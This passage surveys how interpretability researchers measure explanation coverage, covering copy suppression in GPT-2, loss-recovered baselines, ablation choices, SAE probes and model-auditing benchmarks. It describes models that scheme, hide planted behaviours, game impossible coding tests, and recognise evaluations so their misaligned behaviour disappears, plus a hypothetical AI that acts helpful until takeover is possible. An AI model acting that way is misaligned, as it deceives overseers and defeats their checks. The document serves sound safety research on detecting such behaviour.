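Neuroscientists had a similar argument about V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual information. Since David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work around 1960, researchers had known that many V1 cells respond to edges at a particular angle in a particular part of the visual field. Textbooks often presented V1 as one of the better-understood parts of the brain.

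The neuroscientist Bruno Olshausen disputed this in *What the other 85% of V1 is doing*. He considered both the proportion of cells that researchers had studied and the proportion of variance in their responses that models explained. Multiplying the two gives the total share explained, so models that explained 40% of the variance in 40% of the cells would account for 16% of the total. Olshausen put the unexplained share at about 85%, and noted that standard models predicted V1 responses to natural images poorly.

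Low coverage was a strong argument against the claim that neuroscientists understood V1, but it was no reason to deny that V1 cells respond to edges. Researchers could show an animal an edge, rotate it and watch the response change. Olshausen's own proposals about what the other 85% of V1 is doing concerned how the brain infers a scene from ambiguous images. He suggested what the known responses might be for and what else V1 might do.

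The comparison also shows how coverage can matter indirectly. In another set of lecture slides, Olshausen discusses sampling bias. Experimenters who record only from cells that fire above a certain rate miss the quieter ones, so the cells they study may not be typical. Interpretability researchers may have the same problem. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in *All's Fair in Love and Love* that they found no other head as clean as L10H7 in the larger models they examined. The mechanism can be real in L10H7 but still be a poor guide to most heads.

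### How accuracy trades off against simplicity

If an explanation can be true but incomplete, researchers need a way to decide whether adding to it improves it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw criteria for this from the philosophy of science. They define accuracy as the probability that an explanation assigns to the data it was built to explain. They weigh accuracy against complexity, which can be measured by the length of the explanation or of the shortest program that generates it. They also value fruitfulness, or how well the explanation predicts new data.

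They combine accuracy and complexity in a criterion they call being hard to vary. An explanation E meets it when no small change would increase

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

Suppose that adding an exception to an explanation takes 20 bits and makes the observed data 2⁸ times as probable. The score gains 8 bits for better fit and loses 20 for added length, a net fall of 12, so the researchers should leave the exception out. The best available explanation can therefore predict some of the data badly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi name simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between explanations, and don't set a minimum for accuracy.

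The criterion gives less support to low coverage as the amount of data grows, because the total gain in accuracy from including the exception increases while the length of its description stays the same. With ten times as much data of the same kind, the exception would gain 80 bits in accuracy and still take only 20 to describe, so the researchers should include it. Since they can run a language model on as much text as they like, any real regularity that someone can state briefly will eventually be worth adding. Simplicity is a good reason to leave out details that hardly affect prediction, but not to stop looking when half of a head's effect is unexplained.

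Ayonrinde and Jaburi also warn that a plausible explanation may be incomplete, or may not correspond to anything in the model, and so give only an illusion of understanding. They cite two teams that analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that both seemed valid but were inconsistent with each other, so at most one could be right. Defending an explanation as partly true therefore requires evidence that it fits better than its rivals, not just that it fits.

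### When "partly right" stops being testable

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require every mechanistic explanation to be falsifiable. A partial explanation can easily become unfalsifiable, because its defenders can attribute every failed prediction to some other mechanism in the network.

The copy-suppression study came close to this problem in one respect. McDougall and colleagues looked for cases where their ablation failed even though the head's behaviour looked like copy suppression. They worked out why and adjusted the ablation, repeating this until it captured everything that looked like copy suppression to them. This is a sensible way to improve a description, and it is how they discovered the role of related words. But it meant that their judgement of what counts as copy suppression guided the test of how much copy suppression there was.

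They reduced this problem by defining "related" explicitly. Two tokens count as related if they differ in capitalisation, a leading space or plural form, if they share a root, or if one is a fragment of the other because of how GPT-2 splits words. The explanation can still fail under this definition, whereas counting any pair of words with vaguely similar meanings could have turned almost every failure into a success.

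The evidence from weights is valuable because it covers the whole vocabulary rather than examples someone chose, and the researchers could have found that most tokens don't suppress themselves. However, it shows only what the head would do with idealised inputs. When the researchers reduced each attended token in real text to its idealised version, the head's attention to it fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. The weights therefore show that the head can suppress copying, but measuring how much it does so requires interventions on real text.

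One such intervention, the causal test that produced the 25% score, refuted part of the account. McDougall and colleagues had long believed that the head reads mainly the direction for the predicted token, and they admit that they had only run experiments that made this look true. The test didn't refute the broader claim, because that claim is about which tokens the head attends to and what happens to their scores. It would also have been refuted if attention had gone mostly to words that the model wasn't predicting.

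Nanda agreed in the dialogue that it would be very bad if the remaining 50% contained a different algorithm. There is some evidence against that in this case. In the examples where the predicted token's direction mattered most to the head's attention, the rest of the signal tended to matter more as well. If the rest served an unrelated function, you would expect many cases where it mattered alone, but the researchers seldom found them.

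The most convincing support comes from cases that the explanation wasn't designed to cover. Earlier researchers had found "anti-induction" heads. Given "Barack Obama" and then "Barack" again, these heads lower the score of "Obama". McDougall and colleagues suspected that this was copy suppression, since other heads would be predicting "Obama" at that point. They tested the heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where grammar and meaning can't help, and on sentences like the one about Mary and John. L10H7 scored highest of all GPT-2 Small's heads on both tests.

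The mechanism also explains part of how the model compensates for ablation. When researchers remove the three main heads that copy the correct name in the Mary and John task, later heads partly make up for the loss. If copy suppression is right, L10H7 and a similar head should then push less against the correct name, because there is less copying to suppress. They do, and their change accounts for 39% of the compensation. Other heads compensate in a different way, which the mechanism doesn't explain.

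*Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher et al., 2025) later tested copy suppression against a rival explanation. It examined heads that help a model state a fact it has learned when the prompt contradicts that fact. These heads might detect and suppress false statements, or they might suppress whatever the model is about to copy. If they suppress all copying, strengthening them should sometimes make the model less likely to answer correctly when the prompt is true, and Campregher and colleagues found that it can. The heads' behaviour also varied by subject matter and was more specialised in larger models, so general copy suppression may describe those models less well.

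Independent evidence of this kind can establish a mechanism at a coverage well below 77%, but it needs to come from methods that could give conflicting results. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of copy suppression grades the claim by type of evidence. In judging whether copy suppression is a sound concept, it rates structural plausibility strongest and convergence, the agreement of different measures, weakest. The gap between 82% and 45% for the same ablation illustrates the weak convergence.

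## The view that the required coverage depends on the claim

Greenblatt wanted explanations to recover 99% of the loss, whereas the best example Nanda offered accounted for 77% of one head's effect. They were partly discussing different claims. One well-supported instance is enough to show that a model contains a mechanism for X. To show that it contains no such mechanism, researchers must rule one out everywhere in the network, including in the parts that nobody has explained. On the third view of coverage, no single threshold could suit both claims.

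An existence claim can be well supported by a result that has very little coverage. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) studies models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. One of its methods is the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. While one model was giving hints, the probability of its secret word, "smile", peaked at around layers 30 to 37, although the model never output the word. The peak explains almost nothing about how the model composes hints, but it is good evidence that the model represents the word internally. The absence of a peak would have been much weaker evidence that the model had no secret, because it might represent the word in a form that the logit lens doesn't detect.

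### How much a failed search proves

The 2023 dialogue discusses an ambitious exclusion claim called enumerative safety, in which researchers would try to list every feature in a model to rule out a deceptive one. Nanda was fairly pessimistic about this and thought it would need to meet something like a 99.9% standard. A single missed feature could make the exclusion claim false, so this standard is consistent with his defence of copy suppression at 77%. If a model had a million features, a list of 99% of them would leave out 10,000.

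Another suggestion in the dialogue was to drop the single threshold and ask how strongly a given level of coverage favours the model being safe. A simple calculation shows how this might work. Suppose that researchers would find a dangerous mechanism with probability d if it existed, and would never mistake a harmless mechanism for a dangerous one. If they search and find nothing, the likelihood ratio in favour of its absence is

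P(find nothing | absent) / P(find nothing | present) = 1 / (1 − d)

| Chance of finding the mechanism if it exists | Likelihood ratio for absence | Probability that it exists, if 10% beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.5 | 6.7% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 100 | 0.11% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.011% |

An explanation with low coverage therefore provides only weak evidence of absence. How much certainty someone needs depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

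However, d isn't the same as coverage, because it depends both on whether the dangerous mechanism lies in the part that researchers have explained and on whether they would recognise it there. The dialogue's sceptics raised both problems about scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. The unexplained components could contain the scheming, and even a complete explanation might be a huge program whose parts are each understandable but interact in ways that nobody foresees. If researchers would recognise scheming only 90% of the time when examining the mechanism behind it, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 10, even at 100% coverage. The sceptics doubted that interpretability would shift their view by more than this factor, even if the field went well.

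Low coverage might also be more informative than it looks, because scheming could involve many components and researchers might need to recognise only one of them. If it involved ten, and researchers had explained a random 35% of the model's components, the chance of missing all ten would be 0.65¹⁰, or about 1.3%, and the likelihood ratio would be about 74. But this assumes that each component is recognisable in isolation and that the explained components are a random sample. Researchers tend to explain the easiest components first.

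The usual coverage metrics don't measure the share of features on a list either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes tests on synthetic data, where the true features are known. Three of four leading SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features, so anyone who read 71% as the share of features ruled out would be badly wrong. The proportions may differ in real language models, where nobody has a list of true features to check against.

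### Recovering all the loss and missing what matters

Vojtěch Kovařík, an AI safety researcher, argued that even an explanation that recovers all of the loss can't guarantee that a model is safe. He imagined a misaligned superintelligence that behaves exactly like a helpful assistant except in situations where it could take over the world. The explanation "it behaves as a helpful assistant" would recover 100% of the loss on ordinary inputs, but using the system would be fatal. Since nobody can tell in advance which inputs matter, Kovařík concluded that a guarantee would require explaining all the loss on all possible inputs.

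The problem remains even if some of the rare inputs appear in the test data. Suppose a hidden behaviour affects one token in a million, and an explanation that omits it does 10 nats worse on that token. This adds 0.00001 nats to the average loss. If the gap between the ablated and intact models is 5 nats, the explanation still recovers 99.9998% of the loss. Requiring an explanation to recover 99.9% of the loss would therefore not rule out such a behaviour, though requiring it to cover 99.9% of features might.

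One reply was that Kovařík's explanation describes the system's behaviour, whereas interpretability researchers want to describe its internals, and a correct account of the internals would include the part that checks whether a takeover is possible. Another was that anyone who explains a high fraction of the loss in terms people can understand must have made real progress, at least on tasks where nobody already knows an algorithm that works. Kovařík agreed and revised his claim to say that the metric is good for tracking intellectual progress in interpretability but isn't enough for guarantees.

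A more optimistic argument in the discussion was that researchers would probably understand nearly everything interesting a network had learned in training if they explained 99.9% of its loss and used a method such as causal scrubbing to check that the explanation matched the network. In typical stories about deceptive AI, the system reasons about its deception on a fairly large share of inputs, so it would be hard to explain that much of the loss while leaving this reasoning out.

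Whether this works depends on how the deceptive reasoning affects predictions on ordinary inputs. If the model predicts well because it has worked out that it should appear helpful for now, an explanation that omits this reasoning will be less accurate and score lower. But if the model has a separate trigger that does nothing until a rare phrase appears, researchers can omit the trigger without increasing the loss. Loss recovered is better evidence against the first kind of deception than against a backdoor, and the optimistic argument explicitly includes the possibility that someone inserted a backdoor outside ordinary training.

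### Judging explanations by their usefulness

Even if interpretability can't rule out scheming, it might catch some of it without high coverage. Oliver Habryka, the fourth participant in the dialogue, hoped that researchers might ask a model an innocuous question and see features related to murder and deception become active. He accepted that poor coverage would cause them to miss most deception, but thought a positive result would clearly mean something. The reply was that simpler methods, such as asking the model questions or training a classifier on its activations, would probably detect deception better. Neither of these methods is meant to explain the model.

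Nanda's team adopted this competition as its standard. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, argues that researchers should judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by its results on tasks, not by approximation error. They should choose a "proxy task", which gives measurable feedback on today's models, and try the simplest methods on it first. The team had reduced the error of SAEs during much of 2024, but didn't know what a lower but nonzero error implied about their usefulness. The team now describes networks as having some legible structure that drives their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. It is willing to ignore the heuristics, or just limit their effects, and accept incomplete understanding.

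The main example for this view is Anthropic's pre-deployment audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with being evaluated from the model's activations, the measured rate rose to about 8%. They understood very little about how the model recognised tests, and the direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, despite years of work on them.

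Google DeepMind acknowledges a possible confound in this result. If the subtracted direction includes concepts related to misalignment itself, removing it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doesn't think this happened, but ruling it out requires knowing something about what the direction represents. A practical result like this can therefore still depend on a claim about the model's internals.

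### What happened when SAEs had to compete

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, had tested SAEs in 2025 on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a Google chat model, including when the user disguises the request with a jailbreak. They compared sparse probes, which used only a few SAE latents, with a baseline linear probe, a weighted sum of activations with weights learned from labelled examples. They expected the sparse probes to generalise better, because a probe that uses a few meaningful concepts should be less able to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

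They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks that the probes hadn't seen. They also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters. Their score was the probability that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes using a single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

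Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction, which directly tests what the reconstruction leaves out. This probe scored only 0.0018 lower than a probe on the original activations on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The result resembles Kovařík's objection on a small scale, because the reconstruction seemed to keep nearly everything relevant until the inputs changed.

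SAEs did help to find flaws in the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which led Smith and colleagues to notice that only their harmless data contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before comparing SAEs with the linear probe, which was somewhat unfair to SAEs because the probe also benefited from the cleaner data. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could detect such problems about as well, and that adding SAE probes to a set of baseline probes gave no consistent improvement. A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks researchers care about.

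These results are evidence against the claim that SAEs are the best available tool for this kind of detection, and Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority because of them and similar findings elsewhere. The results are less clear evidence against the latents themselves, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the concepts a model uses. If it isn't, even a perfect SAE would do badly with only a few latents. Smith and colleagues listed this among several possible explanations and couldn't say which was right.

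### Searching for planted behaviours

Auditing studies come closer to testing what safety researchers would want from an incomplete tool. Researchers train a model to keep a secret, then measure whether an auditor can discover it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three types of model in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One gives hints about a secret word, another follows an encoded instruction that it won't reveal, and a third acts as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. The auditor, a smaller language model, received the output of one technique and tried to guess the secret.

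The logit lens and SAEs consistently improved the auditor's guesses, so they were useful despite their low coverage. But the best technique in every setting was to begin the model's answer with words such as "My secret is" and let the model continue, which requires no access to its internals. Training on a narrow dataset can leave unusually obvious traces in a model's activations, which can make the internal methods look unrealistically good. To limit this, Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat data for the two model types with small training sets.

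In a larger comparison, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each model on either documents describing its behaviour or conversations demonstrating it, then used one of two methods to train it not to confess. The combinations gave 56 models. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

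| Tools available to the agent | Success rate across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Conversation plus automated sampling of user turns | 53.2% |
| Conversation plus automated answer openings | 51.6% |
| Conversation plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second language model to generate varied prompts, without looking inside the audited model. The five tools that did look inside or alter activations helped on average only with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. There they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they made the agent slightly worse on average. Steering towards honesty lowered performance partly because the steered models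 often confessed to faults they didn't have.

SAEs gave little benefit overall but made a large difference in one case. The agent was looking for a model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation, which it found in 1 of 16 runs without SAEs and 8 of 16 with them. Active SAE latents related to AI governance and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. This lead was useful, but automated answer openings worked better, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

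In another case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. The SAE turned up a directly relevant latent, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only generic questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A low success rate can therefore be due to a weak agent as much as to the tool's limited coverage.

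Success rates like these supply the quantity d used to assess an exclusion claim. With the best tool, the agent missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs, so finding nothing favours the absence of such a behaviour by a factor of at most 1/0.42, or about 2.4. On the hardest group of models, average success across tools was 22.2%, which gives a factor of at most 1.3. These are upper limits because the classifier that marked the guesses knew the right answer, whereas a real auditor would have ten guesses and not know which, if any, was right. A single audit of this kind that found nothing would be very weak evidence of safety.

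The calculation also assumes that planted behaviours are about as hard to find as natural ones. Greenblatt argued in 2023 that this would be difficult to arrange. A behaviour planted using only simple training methods may be easier to find than natural scheming, but people free to use any method may defeat the tools in ways that natural scheming would not. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their own models may be unrealistically easy to audit, because narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations.

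### Usefulness without a mechanism

A method can succeed on a task without identifying any mechanism. Starting a model's answer with "My secret is" gets the model to reveal secrets but doesn't show how it stores them. Google DeepMind doesn't count the Sonnet 4.5 steering as interpretability, because the researchers used the model's internals mainly to control it. Google DeepMind also notes a weakness in an earlier exercise, in which teams tried to discover a hidden goal that Anthropic researchers had trained into a model. The teams had access to a dataset containing some of the suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search.

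*The pragmatic interpretability trap* turns this into an objection to the whole approach. Interpretability methods require more resources than simple ones but compete with them on the same tasks, so the work that survives will be whatever beat the baseline, whether or not it produced understanding. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes pragmatic research will gradually add up to an account of how models work. It matters less to Google DeepMind's team, which has openly given up on complete reverse-engineering.

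The objection is weaker when the task tests the explanation. In one project that Google DeepMind's team supervised, researchers compared a base model with a version trained to reason at length. The biggest differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model backtracks with "Wait". The researchers suspected that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. They tested this by having the base model write the text and using the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

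This is similar to Shlegeris's proposed experiment of adding an explanation of a large model to a small one. The hybrid's usefulness is evidence for the claim about what reasoning training adds, because the claim predicted that the hybrid would work. The explanation is still partial, because the trained reasoning model decides when to backtrack and the experiment doesn't explain how it does so.

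## What a loss-recovered percentage measures

Loss recovered compares the cost of relying on an explanation with the cost of an ablation. Rearranging the earlier formula makes this easier to see:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with the explanation − intact loss) / (ablated loss − intact loss)

The numerator of a loss-recovered percentage depends on the explanation, but the denominator depends on what the researchers chose to ablate and how. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats, which rises to 3 when an explanation replaces one of its layers.

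| Loss with the layer ablated | Extra loss from ablation | Loss recovered by the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 11 | 91% |
| 7 | 5 | 80% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% |

The explanation is equally good in every row. It always raises the loss by one nat, so the probability of the correct token typically falls by a factor of about 2.7.

The same arithmetic applies to the induction heads that Redwood Research tested. Running two heads on unrelated text raised the loss by 0.053 nats, and the standard account of induction recovered 35% of that, leaving about 0.034 nats unrecovered. If the baseline were 7 nats above the intact loss, the same shortfall would give a score of 99.5%. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the 35% measures how much of the two heads' contribution the account captures, while the 99.5% would measure how well the whole model still works.

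The baseline matters less when researchers rank explanations of the same part of a model on the same text, because they divide every shortfall by the same number. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares two SAE designs and defends its baseline, which sets activations to zero, partly on the grounds that a different baseline would leave their order unchanged. It also admits that zero isn't a great choice and is used mainly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work.

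### What counts as removing a component

Zero ablation is still the usual baseline for SAEs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* both define loss recovered this way. The method is simple, but it assumes that zero means "no information", and training does nothing to ensure that.

Mean ablation, which McDougall and colleagues used to test copy suppression, replaces the component's activation with its average over some set of texts. This removes what varies between those texts and keeps what they have in common, so the result depends on which texts the researchers average over. Resample ablation, which causal scrubbing uses, replaces the activation with one from another randomly chosen input. The replacement may give the rest of the network false information about the current text.

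In counterfactual ablation, researchers write a second prompt that differs from the first only in the respect they are studying. Mueller and colleagues use this method for circuits in MIB. The method is the least disruptive of these choices, but a suitable pair of prompts may be impossible to write for a broad behaviour.

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which an ablation can harm a model. The first is deletion, in which the model loses information that the component was supplying. The second is spoofing, in which the replacement makes the model treat the input as a different one, or puts later layers into a state that no training input produced. Only deletion measures how much the component matters. Li and Janson therefore search for the constant activation that does the least harm:

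a* = the constant a that minimises the average difference between the altered and intact models' predictions

No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less harm on average than the best constant, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants. The best constant already contains no information about the current input, so any additional harm from another such replacement must come from spoofing.

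They then ablated GPT-2 Small's heads and MLPs one at a time on the Mary and John task.

| Method | What it assumes | Harm from the best constant, as a share of this method's harm (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero is a neutral value | 11.1% |
| Mean | The average over the chosen texts is neutral | 33.0% |
| Resample | A value from a random input is a fair substitute | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual | The paired prompts differ only in what is under study | 88.9% |

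For the median component, about 89% of the harm from zero ablation came from inserting zeros rather than from removing information. If something similar holds for whole layers, a large part of a high loss-recovered score reflects how badly zeros disrupt the model.

A gentler ablation lowers an SAE's score because the SAE test uses ablation only to set the baseline. It can raise a circuit's score because, in a circuit test, the ablated values also fill in everything outside the circuit, which can make the circuit itself perform better. Li and Janson compared the best 1,000-connection circuits they could find. Under optimal ablation, the circuit's predictions diverged from the intact model's by 88% less than under resampling and 62% less than under mean ablation.

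Li and Janson also compared the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand with circuits found by a search algorithm. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less divergence than the manual one. Under the other methods, smaller circuits had 84–85% less. They regard this as evidence for their method, because researchers chose the manual circuit using a detailed understanding of the task. The argument is reasonable but somewhat circular, since it relies on the manual circuit being good to validate a way of measuring whether circuits are good.

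Optimal ablation also relies on assumptions. Li and Janson fit its constants to the task, so the constants can encode anything that is true of every example, such as the fact that the next word is a name.

### A hypothesis that did worse than a constant guess

Redwood Research's study of a parenthesis checker shows that a poor baseline can produce odd results. The model is a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced, so it should accept "(())" and reject "())(". The researchers thought it performs two tests. For the first, two heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of each kind. For the second, another head checks that no stretch running to the end of the string contains more opening than closing parentheses.

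When they combined their detailed accounts of both tests and applied causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, the hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss. But the resulting loss was 1.22 nats. Since 26% of the strings were balanced, a program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of

−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) = 0.573

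| Predictor | Loss in nats | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model, labels shuffled (the baseline) | 4.30 | 0% |
| Combined hypothesis | 1.22 | 72% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 87% |
| Intact model | 0.0003 | 100% |

A constant guess would therefore have beaten the hypothesis by 15 percentage points. It scores so well because the baseline is very poor. Shuffling the labels leaves the model almost certain of each answer but makes 39% of its answers wrong, with an average loss of about 11 nats on each wrong answer, so almost any less confident prediction would do better.

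One of the researchers pointed out the problem in a comment and said they should have included the constant guess in their results, but still thought the hypothesis was meaningful. Causal scrubbing preserves the model's extreme confidence, so a few errors can produce a large loss even if most answers are right. For example, a predictor that is right 90% of the time and loses 11 nats on each error has an average loss of 1.1 nats, almost twice that of the constant guess. Adjusting it to give each answer 90% confidence lowers the loss to 0.33 nats without changing any of its answers.

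The researcher expected that a simple adjustment of this kind would bring the scrubbed model's loss well below 0.573, but didn't report trying it. One of the study's narrower experiments offers some support, because its loss understated how much information the model's answers carried. The loss was 0.56 nats, barely better than the constant guess, but 87% of the answers were right, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

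A sceptical commenter in the same discussion replied that people can evaluate models in ways that make them perform worse than a constant prediction, but shouldn't expect anyone else to care about the numbers without extensive justification. That seems fair. The hypothesis may well describe much of what the model does, but the 72% is poor evidence for it. Accuracy or an adjusted loss would have been better evidence.

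### Equal steps in loss are unequal steps in capability

Even with a sensible baseline, the scale can mislead, because equal reductions in loss can take very different amounts of compute. A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its training compute, towards a floor that no model can pass because text is partly unpredictable. If each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the remaining loss above that floor, reducing this excess from 5.0 to 4.9 nats takes about 23% more compute, while reducing it from 0.5 to 0.4 nats takes a tenfold increase. Both 0.1-nat reductions count equally towards loss recovered, but the second may separate one generation of models from the next.

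Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed using compute as the scale instead. They put the explanation into the model, measure the loss, and estimate how much training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. When they replaced GPT-4's residual stream at one layer with the reconstruction from an SAE of 16 million latents, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. On the usual scale, with zero ablation as the baseline, the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss.

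Both numbers can be right in the imaginary family above. Suppose the intact model is 0.5 nats above the floor and the SAE raises this to 0.625. Since 0.5 is four-fifths of 0.625, the reduction that a tenfold increase in compute brings in this family, the model with the SAE is equivalent to one with 10% of the compute. If zero ablation adds 7 nats, the 0.125 nats that the SAE adds are 1.8% of that, so the SAE recovers 98.2%. These losses are illustrative, not GPT-4's, but they show how a small share of a very large gap in loss can correspond to most of the compute.

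Gao and colleagues' result comes from a single SAE and a model from 2023, so it doesn't show what the best current methods can do. It is still a good reason to distrust high percentages measured against a zeroed residual stream. Gao and colleagues warn that even a very poor explanation can score highly on that scale.

Researchers discussing the gated SAE work raised two objections to the compute measure. One was that it requires more than an ordinary loss-recovered score, which needs only the model and the explanation. A compute score also needs the losses of smaller models in the same family and a precise curve through them. The reply was that developers often have such a family already and that the smaller models take little compute to train compared with the largest one.

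The other objection was that compute scores can't be compared between sites in the network. Replacing an attention layer's output with an SAE's reconstruction hardly affects the loss, replacing an MLP's output affects it more, and replacing the residual stream affects it most, so a score of 90% of compute might be poor for an attention layer and excellent for the residual stream. The critic later withdrew this objection because researchers could rescale the compute score against an ablation of the same site. Rescaling works, but it again requires choosing an ablation, which the compute measure had avoided.

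Two models with the same loss can have different abilities. GPT-4 with an SAE inserted may have lost a rare skill that a model trained on a tenth of the compute has, or kept one that the other model never learned. The 10% figure gives a better sense of how large a loss is, but it doesn't show what the SAE failed to capture.

### Must an explanation reproduce the model's mistakes?

Loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so an explanation can get a perfect score on a prediction while changing most of it. If the next word is "war", for example, the explanation can keep the probability of "war" the same but change how the remaining probability is divided among the other words.

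| Next word | Intact model | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| war | 50% | 50% |
| love | 40% | 10% |
| peace | 10% | 40% |

The loss is 0.69 nats in both cases. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of all three words, is 0.42 nats:

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.42

The two measures are closer than this example suggests. If the intact model's probabilities were exactly right, "love" would come next in 40% of similar contexts and "peace" in 10%. Averaged over many such contexts, the explanation would then raise the loss by 0.42 nats, the same as the divergence. With enough text, the measures differ only because the model's probabilities are wrong. An explanation's failure to reproduce the model's errors raises the divergence but can lower the loss.

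Which measure is better depends partly on whether those errors are worth explaining. In a discussion of SAE errors, one researcher argued that a faithful reconstruction should preserve every token's probability, which makes divergence the better measure. Another replied that some differences are probably random noise and better ignored. This second researcher thought that something interesting has probably been lost if the reconstruction gives the correct token a much lower probability than the intact model does, but was less sure when only the probabilities of other tokens have changed. The second researcher was still torn, because it might be important to explain a case in which the model is confidently wrong.

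Divergence is a reasonable compromise because it weights each token by the probability the intact model gives it, so changes to tokens the model considered very unlikely usually count for little. It is also more relevant than loss to a claim about safety, since a model's confident mistakes are among the behaviours worth understanding. Loss is adequate for a claim about how the model predicts text well. SAEBench includes both kinds of score, and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) notes that its loss score puts more emphasis on next-token prediction.

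### How much precision to ask for

Dmitry Vaintrob, an interpretability researcher, argues more generally that people can interpret a neural network only at some chosen level of precision. A colleague named this argument "Dmitry's koan".

He illustrates this with two extremes. An n-gram model predicts the next token from the few before it, using counts of how often each sequence occurs. It is easy to build and contains nothing most people would call understanding, but it recovers most of the gap in loss between an untrained network and a large modern one. If an untrained network had a loss of 11 nats, a trained one 2 and an n-gram model 5, the n-gram model would recover 67%. At the other extreme, a perfect account of a trained network would have to explain every effect of chance in its training, including noise in the data, the particular sample of text and the random order in which the network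 saw it.

The obvious compromise of explaining only what helps the model predict would still include memorisation because, as Vaintrob points out, memorising a single training example helps the model predict that example. Measuring loss on new text reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A quotation that fans have posted on dozens of websites will probably appear in both the training text and the test text, so a mechanism that memorises it will improve the test loss too. No one would want an explanation of the model to include every such mechanism, but leaving them all out would lower its score.

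Vaintrob proposes comparing an explanation with a deliberately weakened version of the same model. Researchers would add noise to the trained weights while using gradient descent to stay close to the original, and stop at a chosen loss. He expects this to remove memorised details first and leave the most general mechanisms. If a mechanism remains once the model has degraded to the explanation's loss, the explanation should include it.

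This would turn a loss into a list of what an explanation of that quality should contain, which a percentage can't provide. But it depends on noise removing the less important mechanisms first, and Vaintrob acknowledges that loss may not be the best measure of precision. The koan also has less force for narrow claims. A researcher can show that a head suppresses the word "love" without first settling how much of the network's memorisation is worth explaining.

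### How circuit scores depend on the test

Circuit researchers usually measure faithfulness by the margin between two answers instead of by loss, but this measure has the same problem. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. They then retested the best-known circuit, which performs the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small.

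The original researchers reported that this circuit reproduced 87% of the model's margin between the right and wrong names. They described the circuit as a set of connections, but tested it by ablating whole components. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, at the token positions the circuit specified, the median score was well over 100%. The scores were lower when they used activations from other prompts instead of averages, or when they ablated at every token position. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the averages.

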